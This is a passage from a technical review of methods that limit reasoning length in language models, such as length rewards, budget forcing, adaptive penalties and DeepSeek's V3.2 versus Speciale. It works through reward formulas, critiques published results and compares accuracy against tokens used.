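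DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview was also trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length reward, to measure how much the length reward lowers accuracy. Across the mathematics tests, L1-Exact was about one percentage point less accurate than this control, and L1-Max matched it. L1-Max often needed as few as half the tokens that L1-Exact did, partly because L1-Exact uses the same budget for easy and hard problems.

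Comparison with the control understates the loss, because training with a 4,000-token limit had already made the model worse at long problems. On the 2024 AIME problems, the original model solved 40.2%, the control 32.1%, L1-Max 27.3% and L1-Exact 24.8%. On the 2025 problems, the figures in the same order were 27.3%, 25.4%, 21.5% and 22.5%. With so few problems per exam, the smaller differences could be noise.

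With short outputs, L1 did better than its size would suggest. L1-Max solved 47.8% of the problems in four mathematics benchmarks, using an average of 816 tokens. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that does not produce long chains of thought, solved 45.6% with an average of 840. L1 was trained on competition mathematics, so this comparison doesn't extend to other subjects.

A tight budget can hurt accuracy, as in one problem that asked for the largest possible real part of an expression containing a complex number. With a target of 512 tokens, L1-Exact reduced the problem to the square root of 104,976 + 186,624, but it gave the sum as 391,600 instead of 291,600 and answered 625.6. With a target of 3,600 tokens, it added correctly and got the right answer, 540. A check could have caught the mistake, and words associated with verification were more frequent in L1's longer responses.

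Later systems have adapted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both of L1's rewards and five fixed budgets. *LAPO* (2025) sets a different target for each question. Its first training stage finds a suitable length, n. The second adds the sentence "I will answer the question with n tokens" to the prompt and gives a bonus to correct answers whose length is close to n.

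### Targets, ceilings and prices

Developers can limit reasoning with a per-token penalty, a maximum length or a target length. A per-token penalty lowers the reward with every token, however short the response. With a maximum length, extra tokens don't lower the reward until the response reaches the limit. With a target length, extra tokens raise the reward until the response reaches the requested length, then lower it.

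The table applies these rules to the 300-token check from the previous section. Without the check, the response has 2,000 tokens and is correct 60% of the time. The figures are calculated from the reward formulas, again with α = 0.0003 for both versions of L1, and are not experimental results.

| Rule | Accuracy the check must add to survive training |
|---|---|
| Price of 0.00005 per token, on correct answers only | 1.0 point |
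| Hard ceiling of 3,000 tokens | Any gain |
| L1-Exact, target 3,000 | None, and it can cost up to 9 points |
| L1-Exact, target 2,000 | 9 points |
| L1-Max, budget 4,000 | Any gain |
| L1-Max, budget 3,000 | 7.6 points |
| L1-Max, budget 2,000 | 13.2 points |

The sizes of these effects depend on the chosen values of α and the length penalty, but the pattern does not. Under L1-Exact, changing only the token budget in the prompt can determine whether the same check is worth adding even if it makes the answer worse, or only if it helps a great deal. L1-Max acts as a ceiling when the budget is generous and as a steep length penalty when it is tight.

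Some designs combine these rules. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* proposes a ceiling with a gradual penalty above it. For each input, the system sets the budget near the short end of the range of lengths among rollouts with acceptable answers. It penalizes acceptable answers that exceed the budget but gives no bonus for staying below it, so it rewards neither padding the reasoning nor cutting it further.

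*LACONIC* (2026) applies a budget to the average response length by adjusting the weight of a length penalty during training. The weight rises when the average is over the budget and falls when it is under. In tests on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview with budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it. Because the limit applies to the average, a model can use 4,000 tokens on a hard question if its responses to easy ones are short enough, but no single response is guaranteed to stay within the budget.

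### Budget forcing

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *s1*, controls the length of a model's reasoning while the model is writing. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the model's thinking when it reaches the token limit, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model then gives its best answer so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and inserts "Wait" instead, and the model continues from there.

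In one example, the model counts the r's in "raspberry" and gets two. The software then inserts "Wait", and the model rechecks the word and finds the third r.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested the method on s1-32B. They made this model by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate a Google Gemini model's reasoning on 1,000 questions, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Preventing s1-32B from stopping raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. Accuracy also rose from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500. On AIME, the gains leveled off by the sixth "Wait". Blocking the end of the reasoning too often could also send the model into repetitive loops.

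A forced stop keeps every response under the limit, but it can come in the middle of a calculation. Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to the model from which they had trained L1. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the budget-forced model's, and more than double it. They attribute the gap to forced stops often interrupting the reasoning and to L1 having learned to plan a shorter solution. The gap narrowed at longer lengths.

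A forced answer is still much better than none. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B a limit of 4,000 tokens, within which it finished none of its AIME responses and only about 4% of its GPQA responses. Forcing an answer at the limit raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on AIME and 56.2 on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing could account for up to about 25 points of the GPQA gain. The rest suggests that the model had often done enough reasoning to answer but had not stopped.

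### Does adding "Wait" help?

The original evidence that "Wait" works better than other words is weak. Muennighoff and colleagues compared several ways of twice preventing s1-32B from stopping. With "Wait", the model solved one more AIME problem than with "Hmm" or "Alternatively", and "Hmm" did equally well on MATH500 and GPQA. When they kept the model reasoning without inserting a word, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. Some cue to continue therefore seems to help, but the choice of word made little difference.

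Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the two halves of budget forcing separately. Much of the steady rise in accuracy with token count in *s1* comes from the forced stops. If a model fails with a limit of 500 tokens but can finish with a limit of 8,000, accuracy rises between the two, but only toward the level the model would reach without any limit. Wu found the same pattern in models that had no training on long reasoning.

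Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects. After the fourth insertion, s1-32B repeatedly changed its answer to one AIME problem, so its score went up and down. Wu also appended "Wait" up to twice to the finished responses of four other models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stayed at 77.8% on AIME 2024 throughout and kept its previous answer about 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed its answers more often, and its score rose from 15.6% to 18.9%. A user who can't tell which answer is right doesn't know when to stop adding "Wait".

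Extending reasoning further can reduce accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports a test in which accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as repeated prompts to "wait" increased the average reasoning length from 385 to 1,100 tokens. By 15,980 tokens, accuracy had fallen to 70.3%.

The position of "Wait" helps to explain these results. *Oops, Wait* (2026) measured how likely two models, including s1-32B's successor s1.1-32B, were to give each possible answer at successive points in their reasoning. The probability of the correct answer often jumped at one point. A "wait" before that jump tended to introduce an attempt to revise the reasoning, while a later one usually led to a recheck of a settled answer. Budget forcing adds "Wait" when the model is ready to stop, which will usually be after the jump.

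An inserted "Wait" also carries less information than one the model writes itself. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, gave models partial solutions, some correct and some with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded how often "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. A version of the open model OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning wrote it after 73.7% of the faulty solutions and 25.4% of the correct ones. For this model, "wait" signals a possible error. But the software inserts the word whether or not the answer is right, so a model that has learned to revise its work after "wait" may abandon a correct answer.

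Kou and colleagues also traced where the habit comes from. Among models that didn't already use the word, reinforcement learning introduced it in only 1 of 18 runs, whereas training to imitate written reasoning introduced it in 13 of 14 models. Muennighoff and colleagues used this kind of imitation training for s1-32B.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) tests the opposite intervention, preventing a model from writing "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and similar words, and reports shorter reasoning with acceptable accuracy. Together with Wu's results, this suggests that many of the rechecks that follow "wait" don't change the answer.

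### Temporary limits and lasting habits

Budget forcing does not update the model's weights, so it cannot change the model's dispositions. A forced stop at 2,000 tokens may cut off a later check, but the check returns if the user lifts the limit. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty changes how likely the model is to begin the check, even in later use without a token budget.

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens and gave no reward to attempts that reached the limit without an answer. On AIME problems with the same limit, the trained model was 34.8 percentage points more accurate than the original. When both could write up to 64,000 tokens, the trained model was 30.2 points less accurate and used an average of about 5,000 tokens, while the original used about 27,000.

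Replacing the trained model's final answer with "Wait" to make it continue, up to four times, did not undo the effect. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy did not change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 points on a set of programming problems. The model had apparently lost some of its ability to use extra reasoning, and was not just stopping too soon.

Training a model on the output of budget forcing can have a similar effect. Zavidnyi and colleagues cut some of the original model's long solutions at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer, and kept the solutions whose answers were correct. After training to imitate them, the model solved 40.4% of AIME problems with a 64,000-token limit, down from 78.8%. It scored 83.0% when trained instead on solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, so the harm came from imitating interrupted reasoning rather than from the examples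 being short.

Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that putting the budget in the prompt during training, as LCPO does, might reduce this loss, because the model could learn to be brief only when the prompt sets a small budget. They did not test this, and L1 was never trained with a target above 4,000 tokens, so its results don't show whether a model trained this way can still make good use of a much larger budget.

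## Why do simple penalties damage training, and what replaces them?

Training with a length penalty can reduce accuracy even when every correct answer receives a higher reward than every wrong one. Methods such as GRPO compare rollouts within a group, which can magnify the effect of a small penalty. Accuracy can also suffer if the penalty starts before the model has learned to solve the task. Newer methods change how rollouts are compared, when the penalty applies, or how much length is penalized.

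### Dividing by the standard deviation

Arora and Zanette show that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel α, the strength of their penalty. Suppose every rollout for a question is correct and the rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response has a reward of 1, so its advantage is:

(1 − (1 − α/2)) / (α/√12) = √12/2 = √3 ≈ 1.73

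α cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so a penalty with α = 0.001 pushes the model toward short answers as hard as one with α = 0.4. The only correct answer in a group of four also gets an advantage of 1.73, so the shortest attempt at an easy question can count as much as the only success on a hard one.

When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the reward gap between them accounts for most of the standard deviation. Take three correct rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, scored by Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.2. If a fourth rollout is wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.39, and the advantages of the shortest and longest correct rollouts differ by 0.28. Without the wrong rollout, the standard deviation is about 0.04 and the difference is 2.45, nearly nine times as large. This larger difference is the same for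 any positive α.

When Arora and Zanette trained a model with the division, its responses shortened rapidly and its accuracy dropped sharply. Their method and Dr. GRPO both omit the division. Several of the methods below keep it, so the same coefficient can have very different effects in two papers.

### Length collapse

A length penalty can also harm training if it starts too early. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, applied Kimi k1.5's length reward from the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles involving two to eight people. The model's responses soon collapsed to very short outputs, and its accuracy became unstable or fell.

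Kimi's formula explains much of this. It penalizes long wrong attempts but not short ones, so when every attempt at a question fails, training favors the short failures, much as it does under a per-token penalty. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it can't easily recover a kind of attempt it has stopped making. Yuan and colleagues also found that the reasoning became less diverse.

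The Kimi Team avoided the problem by training without the penalty first. That produces a shorter final model, but the developer has already paid for the long rollouts of the first stage. Yuan and colleagues instead apply a "lazy" penalty within the main training run. Their method, Short-RL, works as follows, with the settings they used for the logic puzzles:

1. Measure the accuracy of the current batch. If it is more than 5 percentage points below the best so far, give no length rewards in this batch.
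2. Otherwise, find the shortest and longest correct responses to each question. Wrong responses get a length reward of 0.
3. Give 0.5 to each correct response within 200 tokens of the shortest correct one.
4. Give every longer correct response 0.5 − (L − L_shortest)/(L_longest − L_shortest).

Correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get length rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Responses of 2,000, 2,100 and 2,150 tokens all get 0.5, whereas Kimi's formula would give them rewards ranging from 0.5 to −0.5. The tolerance doesn't entirely remove that flaw, because if the longest response had 2,201 tokens, it would fall just outside the band and get −0.5.

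The accuracy test in step 1 compares current accuracy with the best so far, so it detects drops in accuracy but doesn't establish that the model is already accurate. The penalty can therefore apply on the first batch, when the current accuracy is by definition the best so far. In practice, accuracy fluctuated enough early in training that the test often switched the penalty off. The penalty applied more regularly once accuracy had settled.

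The logic puzzle results distinguish the average response length during training, which determines how much compute training takes, from the length at the end of training.

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Tokens during training | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi's reward, added in a later stage | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 68% | 772 | 843 |
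| ThinkPrune | 76% | 832 | 793 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 889 | 535 |

The 1,477 figure for the Kimi method covers only its first stage. The 14-point gain over training without a penalty is unusual. In three training setups for mathematics, Short-RL changed average accuracy by −0.1 to +1.7 points while shortening responses during training by 11 to 33%. More generally, the model can learn the task and shorten its answers in the same run.

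In ablations, exempting wrong answers from the penalty was enough to prevent the most severe collapse, which supports the explanation based on short failures. Removing the tolerance band gave the shortest responses but lowered accuracy, while bands of 100, 200 and 300 tokens gave similar accuracy. Keeping the penalty on regardless of accuracy also shortened responses but reduced the number of correct answers.

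### Wrong answers in the baseline

Exempting wrong answers from the penalty doesn't remove their influence, because they still enter the group average. Peng and colleagues call the result dilution of the length baseline. Let p be the share of correct rollouts in a group and L̄ their average length. With a linear penalty of λ per token on correct answers only, the group's mean reward is p(1 − λL̄). Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct rollout is:

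A = (1 − p) − λ(L − pL̄)

The formula compares the rollout's length with pL̄ instead of L̄. If three of four rollouts are correct and average 2,000 tokens, the comparison length is 1,500, so the formula penalizes a correct response of average length for 500 excess tokens.

This effect grows with the size of the penalty. For a correct response of average length, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − λL̄). With λ = 0.00005 and an average of 2,000 tokens, the response loses 10% of the advantage it would have without a length penalty. With an average of 16,000 tokens, it loses 80%. Dilution therefore weakens the reinforcement for being correct, most of all on questions with long solutions. It doesn't change which of two correct responses is reinforced more, because it lowers both advantages by the same amount.

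Peng and colleagues' remedy, dynamic decoupled conditional advantage (DDCA), calculates correctness and length separately:

1. Compute each rollout's correctness advantage, which is its score of 1 or 0 minus the average score of the others.
2. Among the correct rollouts only, convert each length to a number between 0 and 1 with Arora and Zanette's sigmoid, and subtract the average of the other correct rollouts.
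3. Multiply the result by the share of correct rollouts, p, and by a fixed coefficient β. Subtract this from the correctness advantage.

For the group with correct rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and one wrong rollout, β = 0.2 gives the correct rollouts advantages of about +0.39, +0.33 and +0.27, and the wrong one −1. The correct rollout of average length now keeps its full +0.33.

To test the separation, Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with and without it, keeping the factor p both times. With wrong answers included in the comparison, the model averaged 3,973 tokens on MATH500 and 11,111 on AIME 2025. With the separation, it averaged 3,248 and 9,616, and its accuracy was 0.3 points lower on MATH500 and 1.1 points higher on AIME. In their derivation, they describe dilution as an excessive penalty on correct answers, but they interpret this experiment as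 showing that dilution weakens the pressure to be brief. The experiment supports only the latter description, because the model trained with dilution produced longer responses.

### One price for every question

The factor p in DDCA addresses another weakness. Under a fixed penalty per token, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens is penalized twelve times as much as one of 1,000, even if its question was harder and required the extra length. A penalty small enough for the hard question may be too small to remove needless repetition from answers to the easy one.

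Peng and colleagues removed the factor p and kept the rest of their method. Accuracy on MATH500 changed only from 86.2% to 86.3%. On AIME 2025 it fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, although the responses were only about 600 tokens shorter. Some of that drop may be noise, since accuracy on the same exam ranged from 23.1% to 24.9% when they varied β, below the 26.5% in their main result.

On DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the full DDCA method reduced the average response on GSM8K from 1,700 to 672 tokens and left accuracy at 86.9%, while the plain linear penalty lowered accuracy by nearly ten points. On AIME 2025, DDCA used 26% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

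The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a check must add for training to keep it under such penalties, before any division by the standard deviation. It uses the earlier example of a 300-token check added to a 2,000-token response, with a base penalty of 0.00005 per token. The values are calculated from the reward formulas, not measured in experiments.

| Who pays, and at what price | Solved 10% of the time | Solved 60% | Solved 95% |
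|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer, fixed price | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct answers, fixed price | 0.17 | 1.02 | 1.61 |
| Every answer, price × solve rate | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| Correct answers, price × solve rate | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.52 |

Scaling the length penalty by the solve rate has nearly the same effect as exempting wrong answers from it. When both are used, the check adds almost no penalty on a question that the model rarely solves.

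### Adaptive length penalty

Xiang and colleagues use the third rule in the table. Their adaptive length penalty (ALP) estimates difficulty from the rollouts that the training method already collects:

1. Sample K rollouts for a question and calculate the share that are correct, p.
2. Give each rollout the reward R = correct − β·L·max(p, 1/K).
3. Update the model with GRPO or another method that compares rollouts within a group.

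The floor of 1/K keeps a small length penalty on questions that the model never solves. With K = 16 rollouts, the penalty's weight on an unsolved question is one sixteenth of its weight on a question that every rollout solves.

The published formula uses N in place of the L in the version above. Xiang and colleagues define N first as the length of the response and then as a constant, such as the maximum length. The second definition can't be right as written, because a constant would penalize every rollout equally and subtracting the group mean would remove the penalty. Their explanation also mentions a penalty per token "scaled by 1/N", which could mean the response length divided by the maximum, so the exact penalty remains uncertain.

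Xiang and colleagues set ALP's penalty weight β to 0.0000001, so a 4,000-token response to a question that the model always solves would lose at most 0.0004. A penalty that small could hardly shorten responses by itself. But they trained with GRPO, which usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all the rollouts are correct, their rewards differ only in the length penalty, and this division would make those differences count as much as differences in correctness do in other groups. In mixed groups, the penalty would remain negligible beside the reward of 1 for a correct answer. ALP would then act mainly on questions that the model solves every time, instead of increasing the pressure gradually with the solve rate.

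One experiment fits this account. ALP reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average response length on MATH-500 from 2,804 tokens to 679, and still reduced it to 1,063 when β was ten times smaller. However, a training limit of 4,096 tokens also encouraged brevity in both runs. If the account is right, the division would also cancel the low length penalty on questions where every rollout fails, and training would favor the shortest failed response.

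The main results are for DeepScaleR-1.5B, with all responses cut off at 4,096 tokens.

| Test | Before ALP | After ALP |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81%, 2,326 tokens | 80%, 646 tokens |
| OlympiadBench | 47%, 3,309 tokens | 51%, 2,107 tokens |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22%, 3,906 tokens | 24%, 2,254 tokens |

The cutoff favors the trained model. The original averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so most of its responses must have hit the limit, many before reaching an answer. The two-point gain therefore doesn't show that ALP would preserve accuracy if both models could finish.

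Xiang and colleagues also compared how several 1.5-billion-parameter models split their tokens between easy and hard problems. For each model, they ranked the problems by how often that model solved them, then divided its average response length on the hardest 30% by that on the easiest 30%.

| Model | Tokens on hard problems per token on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ALP | 5.35 |
| Arora and Zanette's method, α = 0.2 | 4.57 |
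| ThinkPrune | 2.81 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, before ALP | 2.41 |
| L1-Max | 1.36 |
| L1-Exact | 1.01 |

ALP used 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems, while L1-Exact used 50%. L1-Exact's share reflects its instructions more than how well it adapts to difficulty, because every prompt specified the same number of tokens. Arora and Zanette's reward comes close to ALP without an explicit difficulty term, because it discourages long correct answers most when all the rollouts are correct.

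The model trained with ALP used fewer tokens than the original model on all three tests, including 42% fewer on AIME, although Xiang and colleagues describe ALP as moving saved tokens to harder problems. Its ratio of tokens on hard problems to tokens on easy ones is higher because it made larger cuts on easy problems, using 72% fewer tokens on MATH-500. The 4,096-token limit also lowers the ratio for models that would have written much longer answers to hard problems.

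### LEASH: adjusting the price during training

A coefficient chosen at the start can become too strong or too weak as the model changes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, treat length as a constraint: maximize accuracy while keeping the average response below a target. Their primal–dual rule alternates between updating the model at the current penalty and updating the penalty for the current model:

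1. Give each correct response 1 and each wrong response −1.
2. Subtract λ·max(0, L/L_target − 1), and limit the result to between −1 and 1.
3. Update the model with the resulting rewards.
4. Add η·(L̄/L_target − 1) to λ, where L̄ is now the average length of all responses in the batch and η is a small step size. Keep λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the target is 4,000 tokens and λ is 0.1. A correct response of 8,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9. If the batch averages 8,000 tokens and η is 0.005, λ rises to 0.105. Responses below the target get no bonus for being even shorter. Wrong responses get no length penalty, because they already have the lowest reward.

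*LACONIC* uses similar feedback to hold average length to a budget. Li and colleagues show that training then proceeds in two phases. With a 4,000-token target for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, responses shortened rapidly in the first phase. The share within the target rose steeply over roughly the first 100 steps, and λ climbed until about step 150. In the second phase, λ fell nearly to zero by about step 450, while the average length settled near 2,000 tokens on the training questions.

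Shortening slowed in the same way on AIME problems, where responses averaged 16,900, 14,100, 9,700, 7,200, 7,000 and 6,200 tokens at six successive checkpoints. Most of it happened in the first half of the run, when a model has had little time to adapt its reasoning to the new length. Arora and Zanette suspected that this kind of overly fast change was why their strongest penalty reduced accuracy. Short-RL reduces the risk by suspending the penalty when accuracy drops, whereas LEASH's λ responds only to length.

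The next table gives averages over four sets of competition problems. "Fixed" means that λ stayed constant.

| Model and target | Penalty | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| Target 4,000 | Fixed | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| Target 4,000 | Adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | None | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| Target 12,000 | Fixed | 73.5% | 15,953 |
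| Target 12,000 | Adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| Target 8,000 | Fixed | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| Target 8,000 | Adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 |

Li and colleagues' main result is a 60% reduction in length with competitive performance, but on these problems it holds only for the smaller, weaker model. The 4-billion-parameter model lost about one point when length fell by 26%, and 5.5 points when it fell by 38%.

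Adjusting λ helped in two of the three comparisons and made almost no difference in the third. One reason may be that LEASH divides by the standard deviation when it calculates advantages. When all the rollouts for a question are correct and some exceed the target, λ cancels just as α does, so its value affects only groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts.

The method also needs more tuning than Li and colleagues suggest. They say a single default setting transfers across models and tasks, but they started λ at 0.1 for one model and 0.2 for the other, and they made the step size ten times larger for the 8,000-token target.

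### SWAP: charging low-value steps

Step-wise adaptive penalization (SWAP), the method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, puts more of the length penalty on the steps that contribute least. It works as follows:

1. Divide the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps.
2. Score each step by how much it raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer.
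3. If the response is longer than the median correct response, calculate a total penalty P from the excess.
4. Divide P among the steps in proportion to exp(−g/τ), where g is a step's score and τ controls how sharply the charge favors high-scoring steps.
5. Reward each step for new progress, subtract its share of the penalty, and use the result only if the final answer is correct.

A response 50% longer than the median has a total penalty of 0.5 at the paper's setting. Suppose it has three steps with scores of 0, 0 and 1, and τ is 1. Each of the two steps that made no progress receives a penalty of 0.21, and the useful step receives 0.08. Each token's advantage includes the rewards of its own step and all later steps, so training can also discourage the choice that led to unproductive steps.

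The paper tested several versions on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The first two columns of figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 | 26.7% |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 | 32.5% |
| Length penalty on the final reward only | 48.6% | 4,251 | 29.8% |
| Same fixed charge on every step | 49.1% | 2,250 | 25.2% |
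| Penalty for excess, divided evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 | 32.9% |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 | 33.9% |

With the fixed penalty, average accuracy was 4.3 points lower than with SWAP, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was 8.7 points lower. Responses were also much shorter, so this comparison doesn't show which method would be more accurate at equal length. The evenly divided penalty is a better test. It gave the same average accuracy as SWAP but used about a third more tokens, so directing the penalty at low-scoring steps saved tokens without reducing average accuracy. On AIME 2025, however, the evenly divided penalty scored 25.4% and SWAP 23.3%.

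Training with step rewards but no length penalty produced much of SWAP's improvement over the original model. It raised accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 5.7 for SWAP, and cut length by 41%. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, SWAP reduced length from 8,283 to 4,072 tokens and raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8%.

### The lowest price on the hardest tasks

ALP and DDCA reduce the length penalty as the solve rate falls. SWAP sets each question's target from the correct responses to that question, so questions that need long solutions get longer targets. LEASH adapts over time but applies the same target and coefficient to every question. With the 8,000-token target, its 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points from 93.8% on AMC problems and by 8.1 points from 74.6% on AIME 2025.

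Reducing the length penalty on questions the model rarely solves preserves reasoning that hard questions need, but it also allows reasoning that doesn't help. More reasoning may not raise a low solve rate, because the question may be beyond the model's ability or the reference answer may be wrong. On MATH-500, the model trained with ALP used about 500 tokens on the questions it solved most reliably and nearly 3,000 on those it solved less than a fifth of the time.

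These methods therefore put little direct pressure on habits that appear mainly on hard tasks, whether or not those habits contribute to the answer. Such habits will become rarer mainly if the brevity the model learns on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

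## Do developers of large models use these objectives?

Most published experiments on length penalties use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which researchers can afford to train repeatedly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), for example, starts from two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. It also compares several published 7-billion-parameter models, including one from *DLER* (2025), which combines a simple cutoff with three changes to the training procedure. The DLER model used 59 to 77% fewer tokens than the original on four benchmarks. Its accuracy fell by 2.9 and 3.8 percentage points on the two hardest benchmarks and rose by 1.1 and 1.6 points on the other two.

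In some results, including some from ThinkPrune, further reinforcement learning may have offset part of the accuracy lost to shorter reasoning. A large model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning has less to gain from further training.

At least three companies have described length rewards or penalties in technical reports on models built for public use. Moonshot AI used one for Kimi k1.5, as described earlier. DeepSeek and the South Korean internet company NAVER have also used them.

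### HyperCLOVA X THINK

HyperCLOVA X THINK is a Korean and English reasoning model from NAVER Cloud. Its developers do not state its size, but they describe models of 14 to 32 billion parameters as comparable. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK* report, they trained it to imitate worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A separate stage taught it to control the length of its reasoning, and the last stage added training on human preferences.

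The length-control stage uses the two L1 rewards, one for matching a target length and one for staying under a maximum:

1. Add the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens" to each prompt, with N equal to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384.
2. Train for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward, so that the model learns to follow the number.
3. Train for about 100 more steps with L1-Max, so that it uses less than its budget when it can.

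NAVER used five fixed budgets instead of L1's continuous range so that the model would learn faster, and its largest budget is about four times L1's. NAVER's stated goal is practical and flexible deployment, since reasoning models are expensive to run and can reason for too long or too briefly.

The larger budgets make the choice of α, the reward lost per token of deviation from the requested length, more important. With L1's original value of 0.0003, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens to a prompt asking for 16,384 would earn −3.3 under L1-Exact, less than the 0 earned by a wrong answer of the requested length. NAVER does not give its value of α, which may have been smaller.

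NAVER's main comparisons are between the finished model and other companies' models, so they do not show how much accuracy the model lost in this stage. In its own tests, NAVER limited every chain of thought to 4,096 tokens, so they could not show how well the model used its two largest budgets. The last training stage may have changed the model's length control. It mixed the human-preference tasks with more problems that have checkable answers, and the preference reward scored only the final response, not the reasoning before it.

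### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale

DeepSeek provides the closest thing to a large-scale comparison of different length penalties. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its successor. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists a length penalty alongside rewards for correct results and consistent language. DeepSeek-AI says it restricts tokens to reduce deployment cost and latency, but its account of the training doesn't give the penalty's formula or size.

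The report defines the advantage as a rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a weak length penalty isn't amplified. However, the published objective divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which Liu and colleagues identified as a cause of long wrong answers.

DeepSeek-AI also trained an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty. DeepSeek (2025) announced the two models together, describing V3.2 as an everyday model that balances reasoning against length and Speciale as a model for maximum reasoning that needs more tokens. Speciale was at first available only through DeepSeek's API and could not use tools.

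The table compares them on mathematics competitions (the first four rows), programming, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). It includes Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro for reference. Token counts are in thousands.

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16 | 96.0%, 23 | 95.0%, 15 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5%, 19 | 99.2%, 27 | 97.5%, 16 |
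| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2%, 18 | 94.4%, 25 | 93.3%, 15 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3%, 27 | 84.5%, 45 | 83.3%, 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3%, 16 | 88.7%, 27 | 90.7%, 13 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2386, 42 | 2701, 77 | 2708, 22 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4%, 7 | 85.7%, 16 | 91.9%, 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1%, 21 | 30.6%, 35 | 37.7%, 15 |

Speciale scored higher than V3.2 on every test. Over the seven tests scored as percentages, V3.2 averaged 77.8% with about 17,700 tokens, while Speciale averaged 82.7% with about 28,300. V3.2 used 37% fewer tokens and was 4.9 percentage points less accurate.

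The length penalty may account for only part of that gap. DeepSeek-AI trained Speciale only on reasoning data, whereas it also trained V3.2 on agent tasks and human preferences. Speciale's training also included data and a reward method for mathematical proofs, which could have made its answers longer and more accurate. Proof training is a less obvious explanation for the gains in programming and science, but the narrower training data could have helped there. Both models had some length penalty, so the comparison does not show how either would perform without one.

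DeepSeek-AI also states that V3.2 performs better without the length restriction. It refers to the Speciale results for details, so this statement is not separate evidence.

Gemini 3.0 Pro achieved comparable scores to Speciale with about half as many tokens, averaging 84.2% on the same seven tests with about 14,300 tokens. The two models may divide text into tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain a twofold difference. Speciale's extra tokens probably improved its answers, but a stronger or more efficiently trained model might have scored as well without them.

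### What price would pay for Speciale's extra tokens?

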